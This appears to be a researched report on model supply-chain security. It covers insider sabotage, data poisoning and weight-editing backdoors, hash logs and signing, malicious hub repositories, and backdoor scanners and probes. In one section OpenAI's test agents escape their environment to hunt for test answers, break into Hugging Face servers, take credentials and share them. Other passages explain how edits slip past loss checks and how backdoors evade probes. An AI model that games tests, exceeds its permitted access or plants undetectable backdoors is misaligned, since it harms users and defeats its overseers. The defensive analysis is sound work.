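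The court awarded ByteDance much less. It ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reading of the ruling. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

That month the intern gave his version on a podcast. He said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. He admitted breaking the rules but rejected the word "poisoning". Five people then published a much more serious account under their own names. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the public profiles of three of them and found that all three had interned at ByteDance.

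In Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), these former colleagues allege that the intern began the sabotage in March 2024 by adding noise to the weights of a text encoder used by an image-generation project. They say he later altered the optimiser, the code that adjusts the weights, so that training increased the model's errors. They also allege that he doubled the size of each training step while the logs showed normal values, and made the order of the data depend on the clock so that nobody could replay a fault. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warns that this is one side's account and that the intern had not yet answered it.

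The conduct he admits to is an attack on availability. If the allegation about the encoder is true, he also tampered with weights in the strict sense, and comparing the file's hash with an earlier one would have exposed the change. A hash would not have caught the altered optimiser, because the saved checkpoint would have been exactly what the corrupted job produced. Catching that takes code review or a repeat run, and the alleged trick with the clock would have made a repeat run useless.

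In an unrelated case in Beijing in September 2024, an engineer logged in to a server cluster that his department had been told to vacate a month earlier. His old account still worked, and he used full administrator rights to start deleting another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes of training material and models had been deleted. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and that a higher court upheld the sentence. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted to free up space to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's machines. Cancelling the old account on the day of the move would have prevented the deletion.

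### Poisoned data against direct edits

Neither case is known to have involved a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data as the main way to insert one, and direct edits to the weights as a lower priority. Poisoning pre-training data requires no access to the company, but the attacker cannot control which documents the developer keeps or what the model learns from them. Poisoning the smaller datasets used after pre-training usually requires an insider, who can study the filters first. Developers may also check these datasets less carefully.

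Some of this poisoned data is also very hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned samples even after the researchers had told it how the attack worked. With "inductive backdoors", neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data, because the model learns both by generalising from harmless-looking examples.

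One argument against editing weights directly is that such edits are easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves obvious zeros, and adding random noise makes the model's loss jump. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Developers record it at every checkpoint, so a sudden rise would stand out.

Both examples are crude sabotage, though, and a targeted edit need not behave like either. On text drawn from the original model's own predictions, the expected rise in loss after an edit is exactly the KL divergence between the two models:

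Σ p(i)(−ln q(i)) − Σ p(i)(−ln p(i)) = D(p‖q)

Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 had an average divergence of 0.000015. A language model's loss is usually between 1 and 3, so nobody would spot a rise that small on a chart. Many of the edits in the previous section did far more damage, and a loss check would have caught the worst of them. But the edits by Liu and colleagues barely changed benchmark scores and cost under $2 each, so an intruder with write access could afford to keep trying until one passed the check.

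Poisoning the training data and editing the weights directly also leave different evidence. Poisoned data usually stays in the developer's archive, where investigators can search it. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could expose both a backdoor and its trigger. This takes a lot of compute, requires a dataset that nobody has altered since training, and would miss an inductive backdoor. It would also miss a direct edit, because the attacker doesn't need to put the trigger in the data.

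A hash comparison catches any edit to a stored file, however small. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it against "model swap" attacks, in which someone replaces the real weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. They treat model swaps as a serious concern, and putting an edited checkpoint back in the store is effectively the same attack without the expensive step of training a replacement.

So their ranking is reasonable for attackers outside the company. But anyone who can already write to the final checkpoint or the model store can edit the weights directly, which is quicker and more precise than poisoning the data. Such an edit is easy to detect only if someone compares the hashes, and Banerjee himself suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks.

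### Following one checkpoint

The main defences depend on one another, which is easiest to see by following a single checkpoint from the training job to the server.

The training job runs under an identity that can create checkpoints but cannot overwrite or delete old ones. Evaluators and model servers can read checkpoints but not write them. Nobody's everyday account can both read and write checkpoints, so an intruder who steals a researcher's login can no longer replace a finished file.

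Each time the training job saves a checkpoint, it computes the file's hash before the file leaves the machine and sends the hash to a log that the job cannot edit afterwards. Each later stage computes the hash again and compares it with the logged one. A hash taken before the upload and checked at loading would have exposed the file that Unit 42 swapped in on Vertex AI.

**A log that nobody can silently rewrite.** If an attacker can change both the file and its recorded hash, the comparison proves nothing. One solution is to chain the entries. Each new hash covers the previous hash as well as the new entry:

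hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

In a hash-chained log, changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The developer keeps a copy of the latest hash where the log's administrators cannot reach it, because otherwise they could recompute the chain. Write-once storage, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest for training data, gives similar protection in hardware. Neither method stops someone from recording a false entry.

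Before a model goes into service, two people from different teams should approve it by its hash rather than its file name, since an attacker could change the file behind the name after they sign. This stops a lone insider or someone using a single stolen account, but not two people who collude, and it is weak against an executive who can waive the rule.

**Rebuilding.** When a hash doesn't match, the developer returns to the last checkpoint that does match and repeats the training from there, using the recorded code, data order and random seeds. Processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the rounding, so two honest runs may not produce identical weights. Investigators could mistake a small edit for this normal variation. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into training runs that repeat exactly. Rebuilding also reproduces the effects of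 any poisoned data, so investigators must know how far back the problem goes.

Storing enough checkpoints to undo tampering is expensive. Saving a 70-billion-weight model after each of 100,000 training steps would take 14 petabytes, before counting the optimiser's data. The hashes of all those checkpoints would fit in about 3 megabytes, but they can only reveal a change, not reverse it. Most developers will have to save full checkpoints at intervals and accept that restoring one loses the training done since.

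The evidence for these measures is uneven. Cryptographers have tested hashing thoroughly, and nobody has published two different files with the same hash under SHA-256, the usual algorithm. The other measures have a long record in ordinary computer security, but for protecting a frontier model's weights against tampering they are only recommendations. Banerjee and Aarne cite no trial in which an AI developer's approvals or logs faced a determined insider. They propose that the US government run such tests by having intelligence agencies attack developers' infrastructure and security firms try to poison developers' models. They also acknowledge that many of these controls slow researchers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

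### Security levels written against theft

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights is the usual standard for judging a developer's security. It defines five levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs; level 2, skilled individuals looking for easy targets; level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders; level 4, routine operations by the most capable state agencies; and level 5, even those agencies' top-priority operations.

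RAND wrote the security levels to prevent theft, but many of the measures also make tampering harder. Attackers have fewer ways to alter the weights when developers keep them on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and harden the software that handles the files.

Other measures, such as limits on outgoing traffic, help against theft but not tampering. Stealing Phi-2 at two bytes per weight means sending out about 5.6 gigabytes, whereas an attacker could make Tanveer's edit by sending in a list of changes smaller than 40 kilobytes. The levels also concern break-ins, so a developer could reach level 5 and still train on a poisoned web page. A customer told that a developer meets level 3 learns something about who could get at the weights, but not whether anyone checks them for changes.

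### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers modification of model weights. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The statute sets no minimum standard for those practices, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

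SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a backdoor in a checkpoint and restored a clean copy before anyone was harmed would not have to report it under that provision.

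The European Union's AI Act sets a broader but vaguer duty. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act does not define "adequate". Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

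The Code asks signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. Its security commitment focuses on unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. This covers tampering by an intruder who gains access to the weights, but poisoning through openly published data involves no break-in. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a modest model can harm a customer who relies on it just as easily.

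## Checking that a model file is the one its maker released

A developer's logs and access controls protect a model only until the developer publishes it. After that, most users get their copy from a hub, a website where anyone with an account can publish models. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a version history. In a repository name such as EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B, the part before the slash is the publisher's account. A user's program fetches the files by that name and loads them. The files may come from the maker, from a stranger who has shrunk or retrained the model, or from an impostor.

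### What an attacker can change

The weights are only one part of the download, and comparing hashes with the maker's does not protect every part equally well.

| Part | What an attacker can do with it | Would the maker's hashes expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Plant a behaviour or remove safeguards | Yes |
| Adapter | Add a behaviour that appears once the user loads the adapter | No, unless the same maker published the adapter |
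| Quantised copy | Change the weights during or after the conversion | No, because an honest conversion changes the hash too |
| Chat template | Slip instructions into conversations | Yes, if the user checks every file |
| Loading code | Run a program on the user's machine | Yes, if the user also rejects files that the maker did not list |
| Account or name | Lead the user to the wrong repository | Only if the user gets the hashes from somewhere else |

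The chat template is probably the least familiar of these. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. The template is a short program, usually written in the Jinja language, that assembles this text for every request. Someone who edits it can insert a hidden instruction whenever a question mentions a certain bank, for example. The model then behaves as if it had a backdoor, but its weights are unchanged, so testing them with a clean template would not reveal the tampering. The security firm Pillar Security demonstrated this in 2025 with GGUF files, a format for running models on personal computers that packs the weights and the template together. An attacker can also use a template to compromise the computer if the software runs it without restrictions. In 2024 llama-cpp-python,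 a popular package for running GGUF models, had this flaw.

A malicious adapter is easier for a user to inspect or remove because it is a separate file, as Tanveer points out. That advantage disappears when someone merges the adapter into the base weights and publishes the result as a new model.

### Impostors on the hub

In 2023, Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that the firm then published the model from an account called EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, so the trick relied on users misspelling or misreading it.

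Huynh and Hardouin give weak evidence that the edit would escape notice. They report one benchmark, ToxiGen, on which the two models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful language, so it was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. The experiment also fooled few people, if any. A Motherboard article in the AI Incident Database reports just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository, and Huynh thought the people who downloaded the model were researchers who knew about the backdoor. The page had warned that it was not the real EleutherAI, but not that the model had been tampered with.

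Criminals also use model hubs to spread ordinary malware, which is simpler than poisoning a model. The security vendor Barracuda knew of no confirmed case of attackers releasing a poisoned model to the public when it published *PoisonGPT* (2025). But in February 2025 another security firm, ReversingLabs, reported two models on Hugging Face whose files contained malicious code that connected to an outside server as they loaded. The malicious code came first and the rest of the file was broken, so the code ran before loading failed, and the hub's scanner missed it. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a trial than a campaign.

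A more ambitious attack in May 2026 used a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release word for word. Within 18 hours it was the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads, according to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face* (Martinez, 2026). The repository's malicious script, loader.py, fetched a program that stole data from Windows machines.

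Nobody knows how many people ran it. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports that HiddenLayer, the security firm that exposed the repository, suggested the attackers might have inflated the download count. According to Claw Times, most of the 667 accounts that had liked it seemed to be automatically generated. Popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. It is better to look at the publisher's account history and check the address against the organisation's official page, according to advice relayed in Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

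Software can request a model by the correct name and still get the wrong files. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that after a publisher deletes its account, someone else may be able to register the same name, and any software that still uses that name will fetch the newcomer's model. In tests, the researchers used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms. A program that requests an exact version by its hash would get an error instead of the new model.

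### Comparing hashes with the maker's

The first step in verifying a download is to hash every file and compare the results with a list from the maker. Consider a toy model made of three files. Each file contains a single character, with no line break, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The maker publishes the SHA-256 hash of each, of which these are the first eight digits:

| File | Contents | Hash begins |
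|---|---|---|
| Configuration | a | ca978112 |
| Chat template | b | 3e23e816 |
| Weights | 0 | 5feceb66 |

A computer stores the character 0 as the bits 00110000. If an attacker flips the last bit, the weights file contains the character 1 instead, and its hash begins 6b86b273, which is nothing like the old hash. The hashes of the other two files still match, so the user knows which file changed.

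Comparing hashes would reveal even a single altered bit in a 140-gigabyte checkpoint, because the probability that a random change leaves the 256-bit hash the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Hashing the whole checkpoint at 500 megabytes a second takes less than five minutes.

The user must also check for files that are not on the list. Hashing only the listed files would not reveal an added script, which could carry out the attack on its own.

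The user has to get the list of hashes from a separate source, such as the maker's own website or a copy saved before the suspected attack, because anyone who can replace the weights in a repository can usually replace hashes stored beside them.

### Signatures and who made them

A digital signature is a better way to authenticate the list of hashes. The maker signs the list with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid signature for a different list requires the private key. The user then has to confirm the maker's public key or identity only once, rather than find a trustworthy list for every release.

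The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard way to check that a model is the one its maker released. Its model-signing tool hashes every file in the model, writes the file names and hashes into one list and signs the list, so a single signature covers the whole model. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop the tool, and version 1.0 came out in April 2025.

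The tool works with ordinary keys, but a publisher has to keep those secret for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated build job presents a short-lived identity token.
2. Sigstore checks the identity and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties it to a newly made public key.
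3. The publisher's software signs the list with the matching private key and then discards that key.
4. The signature goes into a public log that anyone can search and nobody can silently rewrite.

The log entry lets a user confirm later that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. It also lets a publisher watch for signatures it did not make.

Anyone with an account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so the user has to check whose identity is on it. The next table shows the checks applied to four versions of the attack on the toy model.

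| What the attacker does | Do the hashes match the list? | Is the signature valid? | Is the signer the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the bit in the weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also rewrites the list | Yes | No | Not established |
| Also signs the new list from a personal account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signs the new list with the maker's stolen identity | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

Adoption has been patchy. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and a month later Google said it was working on signing for its Kaggle hub. Sigstore is better established in ordinary software, where npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, both support it. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes to a repository but doesn't require it, so users often have no signature to check.

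Even a valid signature from the right maker shows only that the maker vouched for those exact files. Mithril Security could have validly signed PoisonGPT under its own name. A developer who had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model in good faith. Finding out how a model behaves requires testing it.

**Copies made after signing.** Many users cannot run a large model at full size, so they download a quantised copy, often from someone other than the maker. Quantising changes nearly every byte, so the maker's hashes and signature no longer match the file, and users cannot rely on them to tell a faithful conversion from one in which somebody also edited the weights.

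The safest course is to verify the original model and quantise it oneself. A publisher of quantised copies can sign them and list the hash of the original, the conversion tool and its settings. Simple rounding with the same version of the tool should produce the same file, so a user with enough storage can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Neither approach helps if the original's publisher is malicious. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user quantises it.

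### Provenance, and Google's warning about it

Provenance covers how someone made a file as well as who vouched for it. In ordinary software, the build system can sign an attestation that contains the finished file's hash, the source code version and its own identity. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, grades these attestations. Its Build Level 3 requires, among other things, that build steps cannot access the secrets used to sign the attestation.

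An attestation is harder to check for a trained model than for ordinary software. People can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare the result, but repeating a model's training may not produce identical weights, even without tampering. Huynh and Hardouin, whose firm was about to launch a product that would link weights to the data and code used to train them, add that retraining a large model would often cost too much.

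In September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers were producing malicious packages with valid provenance (Techzine, *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI*). A group called TeamPCP has been compromising packages on PyPI, npm and the container registry Docker Hub since March 2026. Its malware steals identity tokens from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. The group uses the tokens to publish packages with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations.

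This incident is an example of the last row of the table above. The attackers obtained the means to sign as a trusted build system without breaking any cryptography, and a user who checked the attestation would have found nothing wrong. Google's finding concerns software packages, not model weights, but a model publisher who signs from an automated job relies on the same kind of token. The malware also contains text designed to make language-model scanners refuse to analyse the code, so a user who falls back on such a scanner may not get a warning either.

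Publishers can reduce the risk by signing each release in a separate job that runs no outside code, requiring a person to approve it, and watching the public log for signatures they don't recognise. These measures follow from how the attack works, but no published trial has tested them against this group.

### Formats that cannot run code

The last precaution is to load only files that contain nothing but data. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that run commands, so opening the file can be enough to give an attacker control of the machine. Unit 42's attack on Vertex AI used such a file. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default. But in April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that, in versions up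 to 2.5.1, a specially made file could run code even in that mode.

The usual alternative is safetensors, a format from Hugging Face. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers, and has no place for instructions. This protects the user's machine while the weights load, but it does not prevent or remove a backdoor in the weights, and it would not have helped anyone who ran loader.py.

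A file can do harm without running code if the program that reads it accepts its contents without checking them. HDF5, a scientific data format that some older models also use, allows a file to point to data stored elsewhere. In July 2026 an AI agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face with pointers to files on Hugging Face's server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the server read those files and returned their contents, which included credentials for the company's production systems.

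### What the intruders at Hugging Face could read and write

The agent was one of many that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They had escaped from their test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Soon after the HDF5 attack, they found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers by putting a Jinja expression in a dataset's settings, which the dataset software evaluated without restrictions. Unrestricted chat templates are dangerous for the same reason. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July.

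According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, collected production credentials, retrieved some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the only customer content the reconstruction lists is five datasets connected with the test challenges. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating those datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, since the agents also got into an internal database, production clusters and source code.

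The agents could also write to parts of the hub. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. Agents published their own datasets, and HiddenLayer found that they used public repositories to store their tools and stolen data.

The published accounts differ slightly on whether the agents changed Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's summary, the company confirmed that the agents had write access but found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated job. Someone closed the request and deleted the branch before anything was merged or released. The accounts may be compatible if Hugging Face meant that no changes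 survived or reached users, which is how *Plain English* presents the finding.

None of these accounts reports that the agents altered a hosted model. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). According to noze's summary, the later timeline lists customer-facing models as unaffected.

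This evidence is reassuring, but it comes mainly from the victim's own investigation, and noze noted that no independent forensic confirmation had appeared. In its first statement, the company described its software packages and container images as "verified clean", but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. A user who had recorded a model's hashes before 9 July could check whether its files had changed by hashing the current ones and comparing the results.

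The reports do describe one successful substitution, in which an agent tricked a package server at OpenAI into storing a container image of its own (a ready-to-run software bundle) under the name of a trusted one. Any system that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the replacement. A request by hash would have exposed the mismatch. OpenAI found no evidence that any system had fetched the replacement.

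## Examining a model for planted behaviour

A user who does not trust the model's maker or the maker's training data cannot rely on a valid signature alone and has to examine the model itself. They can compare its weights with a copy they trust, search for a trigger, monitor the model's internal vectors while it runs, or test how it behaves. Researchers have tested all four methods, almost always on backdoors that they or other researchers had planted.

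### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy is more practical for a fine-tuned model whose base comes from a maker the user trusts than for a wholly new model, because nobody outside the maker's firm has a trusted copy of a new model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones shows exactly what the publisher changed, and the user can look for changes that are unusually large or concentrated.

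Tanveer measured how much each row of a weight matrix had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. The edit to Phi-2 had barely changed the model's predictions on the test prompts, but the change in the most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average.

Comparing weights shows where a model changed but not whether the change was malicious, because harmless fine-tuning can produce similarly large deviations. Tanveer trained one adapter for Llama-3.2-3B on poisoned data and another on harmless data. Although the harmless adapter had only half as many training examples, the rule flagged both, with a largest deviation of 14.64 for the poisoned adapter and 14.08 for the harmless one.

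### Searching for the trigger

A user who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor with one prompt. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. A scanner from Microsoft, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, gets round this by drawing the candidates from the model itself. It works in four steps:

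1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model fills in the message and often reproduces text from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious.
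4. It checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The third step combines three measurements into a score, where lower means more suspicious:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one, and backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p(i) ln p(i), which falls as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added, and γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

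The search does not need to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger often activated the backdoor too, and in the smallest model a single token from it did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words could activate the backdoors it tested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The trigger made 41 of the models repeat a fixed hostile sentence and the other six write insecure code.

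| Model family | Planted behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

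The scanner caught 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence models, or 88%, and five of the six insecure-code models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close when a candidate phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of no false alarms among 13 models. The study also ran only the fixed-sentence test on the clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

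That second test matters because the scanner needs some idea of what the backdoor does. Only the first two steps work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole method that way. In the last step, they measured how similar the answers were for one behaviour, counted security flaws in code for the other, and changed the weights in the score. A backdoor that subtly altered medical advice would need its own test.

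The experiment probably also favoured memorisation, because the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples were poisoned. The 250 documents that Souly's team planted were a minute share of the pre-training data. It is not known whether a backdoor planted that way would leak its trigger as readily.

Two small tests suggest that the leak is not universal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 free outputs from a model with a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output had anything to do with it. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, and the trigger was a subject and a tone rather than a fixed phrase. Tanveer tried a simplified leak test on two models. One had learned its backdoor from poisoned data and produced the planted sentence in 31 of 39 outputs, though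 never the trigger. The other had a backdoor edited directly into its weights, and neither the trigger nor the target appeared. This makes sense because a model edited this way has seen no poisoned examples to memorise.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also make a trigger less tolerant of variations. Liu's team had its editing agent revise each backdoor until inputs close to the trigger rarely set it off. Microsoft adds that the scanner requires the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

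Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a belief that the year is 2028, are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover them from a model's internals, assuming the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, so that the examiner would at least not have to guess the wording.

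### Reading the model's internal vectors

Another approach is to detect the backdoor as it activates, using a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a fixed number, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that linear probes could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts their AUC above 99%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of these probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the backdoor's trigger.

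This result is impressive, but the probe and the scanner solve different problems. The probe can react only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to clearing one before deployment. An examiner who doesn't have the trigger may run the probe on a million ordinary prompts without ever activating the backdoor.

Backdoors also may not all produce the same internal pattern. An attacker who knows the probe can train the model to evade it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied backdoors in which the trigger made the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, so a probe that looks for harmful requests could miss it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models that had learned during pre-training to switch language on a trigger. The parts of the model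 that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the output language. A defender may therefore find no separate component to detect or remove.

### Testing adapters with a set of prefixes

Testing behaviour is easiest when a model has a narrow job and its mistakes are easy to recognise. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied an adapter that turns Qwen2.5-1.5B into a security filter, which labels each incoming prompt as benign or as an injection attack. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was an attack that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard, and was labelled "benign".

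Ten poisoned examples had no effect. With 15, the trigger worked 31% of the time on average, with 20 it worked 73% of the time, and with 25 it got every attack in the test past the filter. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% both with no poisoned examples and with 25, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

The adapter's backdoor generalised from the exact phrase to any RFC reference, with an average success rate of 96%. Similar citations of other standards set it off only 17% of the time, so a defender who tried a few typical citations could easily miss it.

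Lelle's detector puts many prefixes in front of attack prompts, then measures the prefixes' average success rate and how far the most effective one stands out from the rest. On 34 adapters, it separated the poisoned from the clean perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger. Without such prefixes, it caught 83–87% of the poisoned adapters, still with no false alarms. The false-alarm rate comes from fewer than 34 clean adapters, so it has the same weakness as Microsoft's.

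The detector also worked on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model and a 1-billion-weight Llama model with the same thresholds. But the Llama adapter had learned to respond to the word "per" instead of "RFC", so a defender cannot predict which part of a phrase a model will learn. With a longer trigger made of common words, one of the two measurements failed completely when the prefixes did not resemble the trigger.

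Lelle also tested a check on the weights, based on how unevenly the adapter's changes were spread across the model. Its AUC was 1 on the original cohort but fell to 0.65 on the larger Qwen model. Even on the same base model, a threshold set for one adapter size missed every poisoned adapter of a smaller size and flagged every clean adapter of a larger one. A defender can read the size from the adapter's configuration file and recalibrate the threshold, but needs known clean and poisoned examples to recalibrate it.

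### A scanner that cleared nothing

Tanveer built a scanner that combines several of these methods and needs no reference copy. It inserts rare and special tokens into typical conversations, looks for unusual internal vectors and searches the output for requests to run programs, download files or take similar actions. It never carries out these requests. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it produces such a request, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is neither.

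Tanveer ran it on 22 models.

| Actual state | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner gave the right verdict on four of the five backdoored models. In several cases it also recovered a token that triggered the backdoor and the resulting request, such as one to open the calculator, which gives an investigator something concrete to check. But a buyer who rejected every model that looked suspicious would reject all 22, because even clean models react oddly to rare tokens.

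The separation between the first two columns may also be better than it would be on new models, because Tanveer refined the rules on some of the same models. An earlier version reacted to a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The scanner is best treated as a way to order cases for review, which is how Tanveer presents it.

### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of the backdoored ones while wrongly flagging 2% of the clean ones. It flags 90 backdoored models and 1,998 clean ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how many public models have backdoors.

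The general formula is

P(bad | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of models that are bad, s is the share of bad models that the scanner catches and f is the share of clean models that it flags. In the example, b is 0.001. A buyer with good reason to distrust a particular maker might put b at 0.1 instead, and an alarm from the same scanner would then be right 83% of the time.

A second test helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. For example, the hub could run an equally accurate second test on only the models that the first one flagged.

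| Models flagged by | Backdoored | Clean | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Both tests, with independent mistakes | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Both tests, if the second repeats half the false alarms | 81 | 999 | 8% |

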